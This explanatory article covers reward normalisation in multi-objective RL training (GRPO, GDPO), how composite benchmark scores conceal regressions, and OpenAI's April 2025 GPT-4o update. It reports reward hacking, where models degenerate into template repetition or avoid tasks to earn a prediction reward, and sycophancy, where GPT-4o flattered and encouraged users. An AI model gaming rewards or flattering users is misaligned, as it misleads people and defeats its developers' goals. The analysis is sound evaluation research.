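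The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and kept the settings chosen for GRPO in earlier research. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
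| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures at both model sizes. The gains were modest, at most about four points, and 0.6 points for format on the larger model. GDPO's runs also varied more in how long they took to learn the format.

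The variant without the division shows the clearest hidden regression in the experiment. Its accuracy rose 11 points above the untrained model's, close to the gain from GRPO, but correct formatting fell from 4.74% to 0%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the regression.

Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to instability but do not test any cause. The difference in range between the two rewards explains it better than a loss of distinct advantages does, since dropping GRPO's division slightly increases the number of distinct advantages. A fully correct tool call could earn six points more than a fully wrong one, whereas correct formatting could earn only one. In groups where all four responses were equally correct, the division would scale up any difference in format, so the model would still get a strong push toward the right structure. Without the division, that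 push would be small compared with the push from large differences in correctness elsewhere in the batch.

### The dip and the decline in mathematics

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps. They used one yes/no reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The training curves for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, show two separate problems.

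Within roughly the first 100 steps, the length reward rose almost to its maximum under both algorithms, and correctness dipped. Before training, this model had exceeded 4,000 tokens on 91.5% of its responses to one set of competition problems, so it had a lot of length to lose. Shortening an answer is easier than solving a hard problem, and the model learned the easier objective first. GDPO did not prevent the dip. It recovered from it faster, and correctness went on to climb past the level that GRPO reached. (The researchers also tried different reward weights and a length reward that only correct answers could earn.)

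After about 400 steps, correctness began to decline under GRPO but kept improving under GDPO. The longest response in each GRPO batch also grew sharply, but the average length reward stayed nearly perfect because a handful of very long responses barely affects it.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the information that GRPO discards, but the curves are not enough to establish that. GDPO changes the order of operations and also normalises over the batch, and either change might steady a long run. GDPO also did not do better on every test. In the same experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 85.2% on AMC, a set of competition problems, after training with GRPO and 84.3% after GDPO.

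### A cleaner test of the order

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (*Two is better than one*, 2026) changed only the order in which training added and normalised the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without giving it any correct answers, so both rewards came from the model itself. The agreement reward was the share of the seven sampled responses that reached the same final answer, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The self-certainty reward measured how strongly the model favoured some next tokens over others, and its values varied far more than those of the agreement reward.

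| Order | Best accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy at step 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise each reward, then add | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Add, then normalise | 69.4% | 46.5% |

Both runs peaked and then declined, but the run that added rewards before normalising them fell by about 23 points, while the other fell by about six. Results on two further benchmarks were in the same direction.

Joarder and colleagues also measured each reward's contribution to the gradient with respect to the token log-probabilities. The gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement when they added the rewards before normalising, whereas the two were similar in size when they normalised first. This measurement confirms that the imbalance was large in a real run, but it is less informative than the fall in accuracy, because the formula for effective weights already implies a similar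 ratio.

The imbalance was especially harmful here because a model can exploit self-certainty. When trained on that reward alone, the same model ended up repeating a short template about working "step by step" without ever giving an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. The reward for agreement between final answers limited this behaviour only while it had enough influence. Even with separate normalisation, the model still degenerated around step 240 unless the researchers penalised the small share of tokens that did most to reduce the variety of its output.

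Ye and colleagues report gains from the same change in image captioning, where their rewards covered accuracy, completeness and language quality. Their largest improvements over earlier systems came from changes that included new rewards and a new length rule, so those figures do not isolate the effect of normalisation.

### Runs in which separate normalisation did worse

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports four failures with a similar method, which he calls Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. He distinguishes it from the method of Liu and colleagues, but both normalise each reward within the group before adding. His 4-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Its five rewards covered the overlap between its answer and the reference (F1), grounding, cost, redundancy and its actions.

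| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five rewards, each normalised separately | Failed |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| G3 | Strategy rewards that depend on correctness | Ran out of memory near step 213 without learning |
| G4 | A budget for each reward's contribution | No learning by about step 250 |

None of them beat Verma's earlier v5 run, which added the rewards first. He concludes that separate normalisation needs rewards that vary independently, and that his did not, because a model that searches well also grounds its answers well and spends more. This explanation is only partly right, because when two rewards rise and fall together, their normalised advantages have the same sign and reinforce each other. However, a penalty on the cost of searching does oppose a reward for the answers that searching makes possible.

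Verma's other diagnosis, that the F1 signal was diluted, is more convincing. If five normalised rewards have equal weights and vary independently, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance of their sum. In v5, the secondary rewards depended on correctness, which kept correctness dominant.

Verma calls the four runs "a clean negative", which overstates the case. One run ran out of memory, G1 and G2 have no recorded best score or stopping point, and v5 also included a technique for preserving variety in the model's output. The baseline is uncertain too. In Verma's test, a version of v5 scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from one set, but two later evaluations of v5 on 500 questions gave 44.0% and 55.6%.

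*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence. The models played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with up to 50 steps per episode. They earned 10 points for completing the task. Wang added a reward for predicting what the game would show next, worth at most 0.1 points per episode.

That limit gave no protection under GRPO. When every episode in a group failed, the task reward was the same for all of them, so the prediction reward supplied most of the remaining differences. If λ is the coefficient on the prediction reward and p is the accumulated prediction score, the advantage in such a group is approximately:

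A = λ(p − mean(p)) / (λ · std(p)) = (p − mean(p)) / std(p)

Normalisation cancels the coefficient, so the model still collapsed when Wang reduced it from 0.1 to 0.01. The model learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

The table gives success rates over 140 games for Qwen3-4B, using the first random seed of each version.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
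| Task reward, GRPO | 42.9% |
| Task and prediction rewards, GRPO | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction rewards, normalised separately | 27.9% |
| Task and prediction rewards, GRPO without the division | 52.9% |
| Task reward, GRPO without the division | 57.9% |

Normalising the rewards separately, with the prediction reward's contribution capped at λ, avoided the collapse but still ended 15 points below training on the task reward alone. With another seed, it scored 32.1%, compared with 40.7% for the task reward alone. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so the loss is likely but not certain. The prediction reward's advantages were slightly larger in the version without the division, which did no worse than the ordinary baseline, so their size doesn't explain the loss.

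### Accidental and deliberate differences in scale

Omitting the division ruined formatting in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment but rescued the model in Wang's ALFWorld experiment. In tool calling, the division would have amplified the format reward, which had a narrow range only because of how the developers had defined it, and they wanted the model to learn the format. In ALFWorld, the division amplified the prediction reward, which Wang had deliberately made small and which a model could earn without doing the task.

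The other results fit the same pattern. In Joarder and colleagues' work, self-certainty had a wide spread because its scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, not its importance, so removing the difference in spread helped. Verma had designed his rewards so that correctness would dominate, and equalising them removed a difference he needed. No study has tested this explanation by varying the scale of one reward while holding everything else constant. Wang's version with the cap also shows that restoring a small weight afterwards may not be enough.

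A developer can find out which case applies before choosing an algorithm by recording the variance of each reward during training, as Verma recommends. Multiplying a reward's standard deviation within each group by its weight gives its influence under GRPO, which the developer can compare with its intended influence.

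## What averages and composite scores conceal

After training, a developer usually condenses a table of test scores into one number before deciding whether the new model is better. The arithmetic resembles adding rewards. A composite score is *compensatory* if a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. How much it can offset depends on the formula.

### How much a gain can offset

Three common ways to combine the scores x₁ to xₙ are:

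- Arithmetic mean: (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n
- Geometric mean: (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)
- Minimum: the lowest of x₁, …, xₙ

The arithmetic mean changes by the same amount whichever score gains or loses a point. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so a point matters more on a low score than on a high one. The minimum depends only on the lowest score.

Suppose a model scores 80 on correctness and 40 on honesty, and one score falls by 10 points. The table shows what would bring the composite back to its old value.

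| Fall | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, 40 to 30 | Correctness must reach 90 | Correctness must reach 107, which is impossible | No gain in correctness can offset it |
| Correctness, 80 to 70 | Honesty must reach 50 | Honesty must reach about 46 | The composite has not changed |

The geometric mean and the minimum are more sensitive to drops in the weaker score but less sensitive to drops in the stronger one. Under the minimum, correctness could fall to 40 without changing the composite score.

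People who build country rankings have argued for decades about whether gains in one area should offset losses in another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that a country has more reason to work on its weak areas when the index uses a geometric rather than an arithmetic mean. If gains should never offset losses, the handbook considers neither mean suitable.

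The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in order to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. The UN technical notes describe the new formula as allowing imperfect substitution. This means that the less a country has of something, the more an improvement in it counts, according to NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Some substitution remains, so a country can still do worse on education and rise in the index.

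The tool-calling experiment described earlier shows where using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean helps. When Liu and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, accuracy rose but correct formatting fell to zero. The arithmetic mean of the two scores rises from 11.3 to 14.6, while the geometric mean falls from 9.2 to zero. The drop is this large because a single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, which also means it cannot distinguish between two models that both score zero on formatting, however much they differ in accuracy.

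The invented model from the opening section is a harder case because it lost nine points of honesty while correctness and tone improved. Its arithmetic mean rises by three points, its geometric mean from 69.5 to 73.0, and its minimum from 60 to 71. The minimum, supposedly the strictest of the three, improves most because tone started as the lowest score and honesty stayed above tone's original 60 even after falling.

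### A real table in which every composite rises

The same thing happened in the mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, which rewarded both correctness and brevity. They tested each model on five problem sets, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B before and after training with GRPO. The last three rows are not in the paper but are calculated from its scores.

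| Test | Before | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6 | 94.1 | +0.5 |
| AIME | 55.4 | 50.2 | −5.2 |
| AMC | 82.9 | 83.8 | +0.9 |
| Minerva | 49.8 | 53.2 | +3.4 |
| Olympiad | 58.2 | 60.2 | +2.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 67.98 | 68.30 | +0.32 |
| Geometric mean | 65.9 | 66.2 | +0.2 |
| Minimum | 49.8 | 50.2 | +0.4 |

Accuracy on AIME fell by 5.2 points, but the other four tests gained a combined 6.8 points, so the arithmetic mean rose. The geometric mean also rose because the largest gain, 3.4 points, was on Minerva, which had the lowest score, and improved that score by almost 7%. The minimum rose too, even though AIME became the weakest test, because AIME's score after training was still higher than Minerva's score before it.

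The results for the other two models, calculated in the same way, differ.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.72 → 51.80 | 48.3 → 47.4 | 29.8 → 23.1 | 29.8 → 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 67.98 → 68.30 | 65.9 → 66.2 | 49.8 → 50.2 | 55.4 → 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.84 → 70.58 | 70.1 → 68.7 | 50.7 → 52.4 | 63.7 → 54.6 |

AIME accuracy fell in all three models, but none of the composites fell in all three. For the 1.5B model, the arithmetic mean stayed flat, while the other two composites fell because AIME was already its weakest test. Qwen3-4B had the largest AIME loss of the three models. Both of its means fell, but its minimum rose because its AIME score had started 13 points above its Minerva score.

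A developer who looked only at the 7B model's composites would therefore gain nothing by switching from one formula to another. All three formulas summarise how good a model is at one moment, and a regression is a difference between two moments. The developer has to subtract the old score from the new one for each measure before combining anything. The results of that subtraction can then go into a single number too. The lowest of the five changes is −5.2, which shows at once that something fell and by how much. (AIME has only 30 problems, so whether the fall exceeds noise needs a separate check.)

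The researchers chose the length limit as a goal, so some of the lost accuracy may be an acceptable trade-off. On AIME, the share of the 7B model's answers that ran past 4,000 tokens fell from 85.6% to 2.1%. A composite that included this goal would make the loss of accuracy even harder to see. If a developer averaged AIME accuracy with the share of answers inside the limit, the score would rise from 34.9 to about 74. The new model might well deserve a higher score, but a reader who saw only the composite could not tell that some of the gain came from trading away accuracy.

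### Scales and weights

Developers often put scores on a common scale before averaging them, because tests differ in units and in how widely their scores vary. The choice of scale can decide whether the composite rises or falls.

Computer benchmark results were often given relative to a reference machine. *How not to lie with statistics*, a 1986 paper by Fleming and Wallace, argued that taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. Suppose an old model takes 10 seconds to answer a short question and 40 seconds to answer a long one, while a new model takes 20 seconds for each. Relative to the old model, the new one takes 2 and 0.5 times as long, a mean of 1.25, so it looks 25% slower. Relative to the new model, the old one takes 0.5 and 2 times as long, so the old model looks 25% slower.

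Their remedy was the geometric mean, which is 1 whichever model is the baseline. That answer is consistent, but not necessarily the one a developer needs. It scores the models as tied, although the old model takes 50 seconds to answer one question of each kind and the new model takes 40. It also hides the fact that short questions now take twice as long.

Another common method, min-max scaling, gives 0 to the worst model in a comparison and 1 to the best on each objective. The invented model could be part of a comparison in which correctness runs from 40 to 90, tone from 40 to 80 and honesty from 70 to 90.

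| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, scaled | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Tone, scaled | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Honesty, scaled | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| Mean after adding a model with an honesty score of 30 | 0.644 | 0.734 |

The raw mean rises by three points, but the scaled mean falls slightly, because the nine-point drop in honesty is almost half of that score's narrow range. Adding one very dishonest model to the comparison triples the range. The same drop is then only 0.15 of the range, and the scaled mean rises, even though neither version has changed.

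Weights have a similar effect. The OECD handbook points out that in both kinds of mean, a weight is a rate of exchange between measures. Developers easily misread it as a measure's importance. If tone has a weight of 0.4 and honesty 0.2, the developer has agreed to lose two points of honesty for each point gained in tone.

Equal weights are also a choice, and the OECD notes that they may disguise the lack of any basis for choosing others. Weighting every test equally can also unintentionally favor one ability when several tests measure much the same thing. A developer who averages five mathematics tests and one honesty test gives mathematics five-sixths of the weight. An average gain of 1.8 points in mathematics then offsets a nine-point fall in honesty. If the developer first averages the five mathematics tests and then averages the result with honesty, mathematics has to gain nine points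 to offset the same fall.

The handbook is cautious about giving overlapping indicators less weight. In one index of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. That might justify giving each measure less weight, or the two might capture different things that both matter. It is impossible to tell which from the correlation alone, so someone has to judge what the measures are for.

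Its worked example, the Technology Achievement Index, shows how much a country's rank can depend on such judgments. The index ranks countries by eight indicators. Finland comes first under every weighting method compared, with an overall score of 74 out of 100 but only 19 for patents. South Korea comes fifth under equal weights and second under weights from experts' pairwise comparisons, which favour exports and university education. Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth, depending on the method.

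Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this kind of dependence for seven machine learning benchmarks. They replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models' scores on that task but keeps their order. They then used an algorithm to search for the mix of noise across tasks that would change the overall ranking most. For a benchmark that averages scores, adding this noise amounts to changing the tasks' weights, since making 50% of a task's labels random halves the differences between models' scores on it.

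They compared the result with diversity, a measure of how much the ranking of the models differs between tasks. It runs from 0, when the ranking is the same on every task, to 1, when the rankings are effectively random.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models whose order reversed | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
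| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs. The search that found these reversals could randomise up to about 99% of a task's labels, which is close to dropping the task. The reversals are therefore worst cases and do not show how unstable a ranking is in ordinary use. But even when the search had to leave at least half of every task's labels intact, it could still reverse 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM.

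The trade-off matters for multi-objective training because its objectives are deliberately different. The overall result depends heavily on the weights when tests disagree, whereas almost any average is adequate and conceals little when they agree.

### Ranks instead of scores

A benchmark can avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the models, not their scores. Zhang and Hardt call such benchmarks ordinal, and those that average scores cardinal. Most ordinal benchmarks calculate a win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task.

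A win rate doesn't measure the size of gains and losses. In the five mathematics tests above, the 7B model trained with GRPO beats the untrained model on four and loses on one. It would still win four to one if its AIME accuracy had fallen to zero. When more models are compared, a drop in the new version's score lowers its rank only if the score falls below a competitor's. A nine-point loss may therefore leave its rank on that test unchanged, while a half-point loss could lower it by ten places if many models have similar scores.

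Ranks also depend on which other models take part. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. On four of them the order is first model, second model, third model. On three it is second, third, first, and on the last two it is third, first, second. The first and second models tie, with a win rate of 10/27 each. Then a fourth model joins. On every task the original three stay in the same order, but the fourth always finishes behind the second model and beats the first model on three tasks. The second model's win rate is now 19/36 and the first model's is 16/36, so the tie has gone. (The paper prints 17/36 for the first model, which is a slip in counting and does not affect the order.)

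This is an instance of Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about voting. If the models can rank in any order on each task, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all three of these conditions: no single task decides the whole result, a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall, and the order of two models doesn't depend on any third.

Zhang and Hardt tested eleven ordinal benchmarks, again by searching for the worst case. They ranked the best 20% of models among themselves, then added weaker models chosen to change that order. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the ranking.

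*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found similar reversals when combining different measures instead of different tasks. It used HELM MMLU, which records accuracy, response time and length for language models on 57 subjects. On high-school world history, Claude-3-Opus had a better average rank than GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When Llama-2, the least accurate of all, was added as a sixteenth, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude-3-Opus. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus dropped a place on response time. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

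Another rule is to prefer whichever model wins on more measures. The order of two models then cannot depend on a third, but the preferences may go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues give these results for formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

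Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If these were versions of one product, a developer who accepted any update that improved most measures would replace GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and lose 25 points of accuracy to save 0.08 seconds and a fraction of a byte.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for conditions that rule out such circles. One is that all the models can be placed along a single line so that each measure has one peak and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them, about 41%, the condition held for all 57 subjects. When it holds, majority preference gives a ranking without circles, but that ranking can still put a model with a serious loss on one measure ahead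 of its predecessor.

### Simpson's paradox

In the examples so far, at least one measure improved. A total can also rise even when every group of questions gets worse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens when the mix of groups changes.

Suppose a developer tracks the share of users' requests that a chatbot handles successfully and gets the following invented figures after an update.

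| Requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 of 500 (90%) | 774 of 900 (86%) |
| Hard | 250 of 500 (50%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| All | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 818 of 1,000 (82%) |

The model got worse at both kinds of request, but the overall rate rose by 12 points because users sent fewer hard ones, perhaps having learned that those fail. The developer can remove the effect of this shift by applying the old mix of requests to the new rates. Half of 86% plus half of 44% is 65%, which is five points below the old overall rate.

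When the test questions are fixed and all count equally, the average must fall if every group's score falls, because each group keeps its share of the questions. The average can still conceal a fall in one group behind a gain in another.

Some tests report accuracy only on the questions a model answers, so the model affects which questions count. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. The old model answers all of them and gets 90 easy and 50 hard ones right, so its accuracy is 70%. The new model answers every easy question, with 86 right, but only 20 hard ones, with 8 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 94 out of 120, or 78%, even though it was less accurate on both kinds and its number of correct answers fell from 140 to 94. Developers should therefore report accuracy and the number of questions answered separately for easy and hard questions.

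### Choosing a checkpoint by its average

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and then pick one to keep. If they pick the one with the highest average score across objectives, they may choose a checkpoint that regressed on one objective over one that didn't.

In the earlier example with three possible responses, the average total reward rose with every update, but correctness peaked after the second. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest total from the first five will keep the fifth, which answers correctly less often than the untrained model. Nothing in the training run prevented the developer from keeping the second checkpoint instead.

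Measures do not have equal influence on this choice even when their weights are equal. If tone varies by 12 points between checkpoints and honesty by 3, the average will mostly follow tone. In GRPO, a reward with a wide spread dominates the total in the same way.

Picking the highest of many noisy averages also makes the winner look better than it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured averages differ only through independent random error, the highest will on average exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard errors. That false gain can hide a real loss in one component. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes the bias, and the developer can then compare each of its scores with the previous model's.

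### What averages are good for

Averages are still useful. Someone who has to choose one model needs to rank the candidates, and will weight the objectives even without writing the weights down. The OECD handbook defends composite scores as long as their makers are open about the method, and it recommends breaking each score back into its parts to see what drives it.

Averages also reduce noise. If each of n tests has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of their mean has standard deviation σ/√n. With five tests and a standard deviation of two points on each, that is about 0.9 points. A small improvement that affects all five tests equally is easier to see in the mean than in any single score.

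But the benefit depends on the change being shared. If only one test changes, by d points, the mean moves by only d/n. Dividing the change by the error gives:

- On the test itself: d/σ
- In the mean: (d/n) / (σ/√n) = d / (σ√n)

So averaging n tests makes a change shared by all of them, such as a general improvement, √n times easier to detect, but it makes a change in just one test, such as a decline in one ability, √n times harder to detect. The factor is about 2.2 with five tests and 5 with 25 tests.

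The strongest argument for a single score is that scores on different tests tend to be correlated. Gordienko and colleagues cite recent evidence that benchmark performance has few underlying dimensions, sometimes nearly one. If a model that is better at one task is generally better at all of them, an average loses little information.

In Liu and colleagues' results before training, Qwen3-4B scored highest on all five tests, followed by DeepSeek-R1-7B and then DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. After training with GRPO, each model did better on some tests and worse on others. Tests that rank quite different models almost identically can therefore still move in opposite directions after a single update. Correlations between benchmarks mostly come from comparing different models, so they offer little assurance that scores will move together when one model is updated.

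### Two published indexes

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted index from a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of a language model's scores on separate evaluations. Gains on some evaluations can therefore fully offset a loss on another, and the weights determine how large the gains must be. If an evaluation has a tenth of the weight, a fall of nine points on it lowers the index by 0.9 points, and a rise of one point on each of the others exactly offsets this. A reader can find the fall by comparing two models' scores on that evaluation, but not by comparing their index values.

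The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does not average scores directly. It uses a statistical model in which each AI model has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch estimates these values together from many models and benchmarks, so it can compare models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks, which a plain average cannot do fairly. A gain on one benchmark can still offset a loss on another, because both scores contribute to the estimate of the same C.

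How much a gain on one benchmark offsets a loss on another now depends on the shape of the curve. The curve is flat near the top of the scale, so a point lost there has little effect on the estimate of C. If the fit minimises squared errors and two benchmarks have the same slope parameter, a point lost where the model is expected to score 95% moves the estimate only about a fifth as much as a point lost where it is expected to score 50%. A decline in a skill that models mastered long ago, such as following a simple format, would barely change the estimate.

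The formula can help find a falling component because it gives an expected score for every benchmark. If a new model's capability implies a score of 73% on a test and the model scores 60%, the 13-point gap suggests that this ability has lagged behind the rest. The previous model may have had the same weakness, so showing a regression again requires comparing the two models on that test. If nobody ran the new model on the test, the index can still assign it a capability, but that capability score will not reflect any loss there.

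## Declines in qualities that nobody measured

Comparing two models score by score can reveal declines only in qualities that were tested. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, did well on most of the company's release tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The updated model was noticeably more likely to flatter users and to agree with them when it should not.

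### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model. The candidates for this update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself.

One change was that OpenAI supplemented its existing rewards with one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's responses. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable response, so the reward can encourage agreeable responses too.

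The combined model went through several checks before launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
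| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions from using the model | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some of the experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that research into release tests. It therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers, and it launched the update because trial users had responded well.

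The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model's behaviour. Fortune describes a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

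### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knows first-hand which changes it made, which tests it ran and what its testers said, but it is much less certain what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, made the model sycophantic when combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift larger. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

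The explanation is plausible. Adding a reward to a weighted sum reduces the existing rewards' share of influence, and if flattering answers earn more of the new reward, the covariance law predicts a push toward flattery. But OpenAI's account includes no ablation, meaning a training run that leaves out one change to measure its effect. It also omits the reward weights and the sycophancy scores for both versions.

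The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs ratings were used in both training and the test. If the model had learned to earn approval through flattery, the flattery would also have helped it do well on the test.

Outsiders had only a few days to examine the update, so independent evidence about it is mostly anecdotal. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a sycophancy test on 30 April, after OpenAI had withdrawn the model. One prompt mentions a claim that plants grow better when people talk to them and asks whether the tone of voice matters. A sycophantic model accepts the premise, while a more robust one gently challenges it.

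*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested a later version of GPT-4o in October 2025. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 pushed back more and was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, but it still averaged almost one sycophantic behaviour per turn. This comparison does not measure how much sycophancy the April update added, because it does not include the versions from before and after that update. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and removed chatgpt-4o-latest, its counterpart for software developers, in the same month. These removals make it even harder for outsiders to run a new comparison.

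### Rewarding only part of a job

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a similar problem with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

Their model has an employer and an employee who divides effort among several tasks. The version that bears most directly on unmeasured work makes these assumptions:

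- The employer cannot observe effort directly, only imperfect measures of some tasks.
- Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance.
- The employee's personal cost depends only on total effort, so more time on one task makes time on the others more costly.
- The employee will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how to divide it.

Suppose a job has two tasks, only one of which can be measured, and the job is worth nothing if the other is neglected. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for the measurable task, even if the employee does not mind financial risk. Any bonus would draw all the effort to the measurable task.

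In a hypothetical example, an employee is willing to spend 10 hours answering customers' letters without a bonus. The employer can measure the letters' tone but not whether the employee checked the facts. The value of the work is the hours spent checking facts multiplied by the hours spent on tone, so neither is useful without the other.

| Hours on checking (not measured) | Hours on tone (measured) | Value |
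|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

With a fixed wage, the employee will agree to spend five hours on tone and five on checking, which gives the highest value. With even a small bonus for tone, an hour on tone earns more than an hour on checking, so the employee does no checking. A larger bonus might persuade the employee to work 12 hours instead of 10, but all 12 would go to tone and the value would still be zero.

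This outcome depends on the tasks competing for effort. When they compete only partly, and the employer cannot measure the second task, the best bonus rate for the first is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of further effort on a task rises with effort on that same task.
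- C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other.
- r is the employee's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the error in measuring the first task.

The numerator is the value gained on the measured task minus the value lost on the other. If the tasks are equally valuable and compete fully, so that C₁₂ equals C₂₂, the numerator is zero and there should be no bonus.

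If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the result reverses. A bonus for the task the employer can measure then improves both tasks, so the employer should make it larger. Similarly, a quality that nobody rewards can improve during training. Lu and Jiang's control run resembles this case, since training on accuracy alone also raised clarity.

### When the score omits something that matters

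Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, apply similar reasoning to an AI system that optimises a proxy, a score covering only some of what its designer wants. They assume that:

- The designer's utility depends on L attributes of the world and increases with each.
- Resources are limited, so once they run out, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
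- The proxy covers fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it covers.
- The system keeps optimising until the proxy reaches its maximum or, if there is no maximum, grows without limit.

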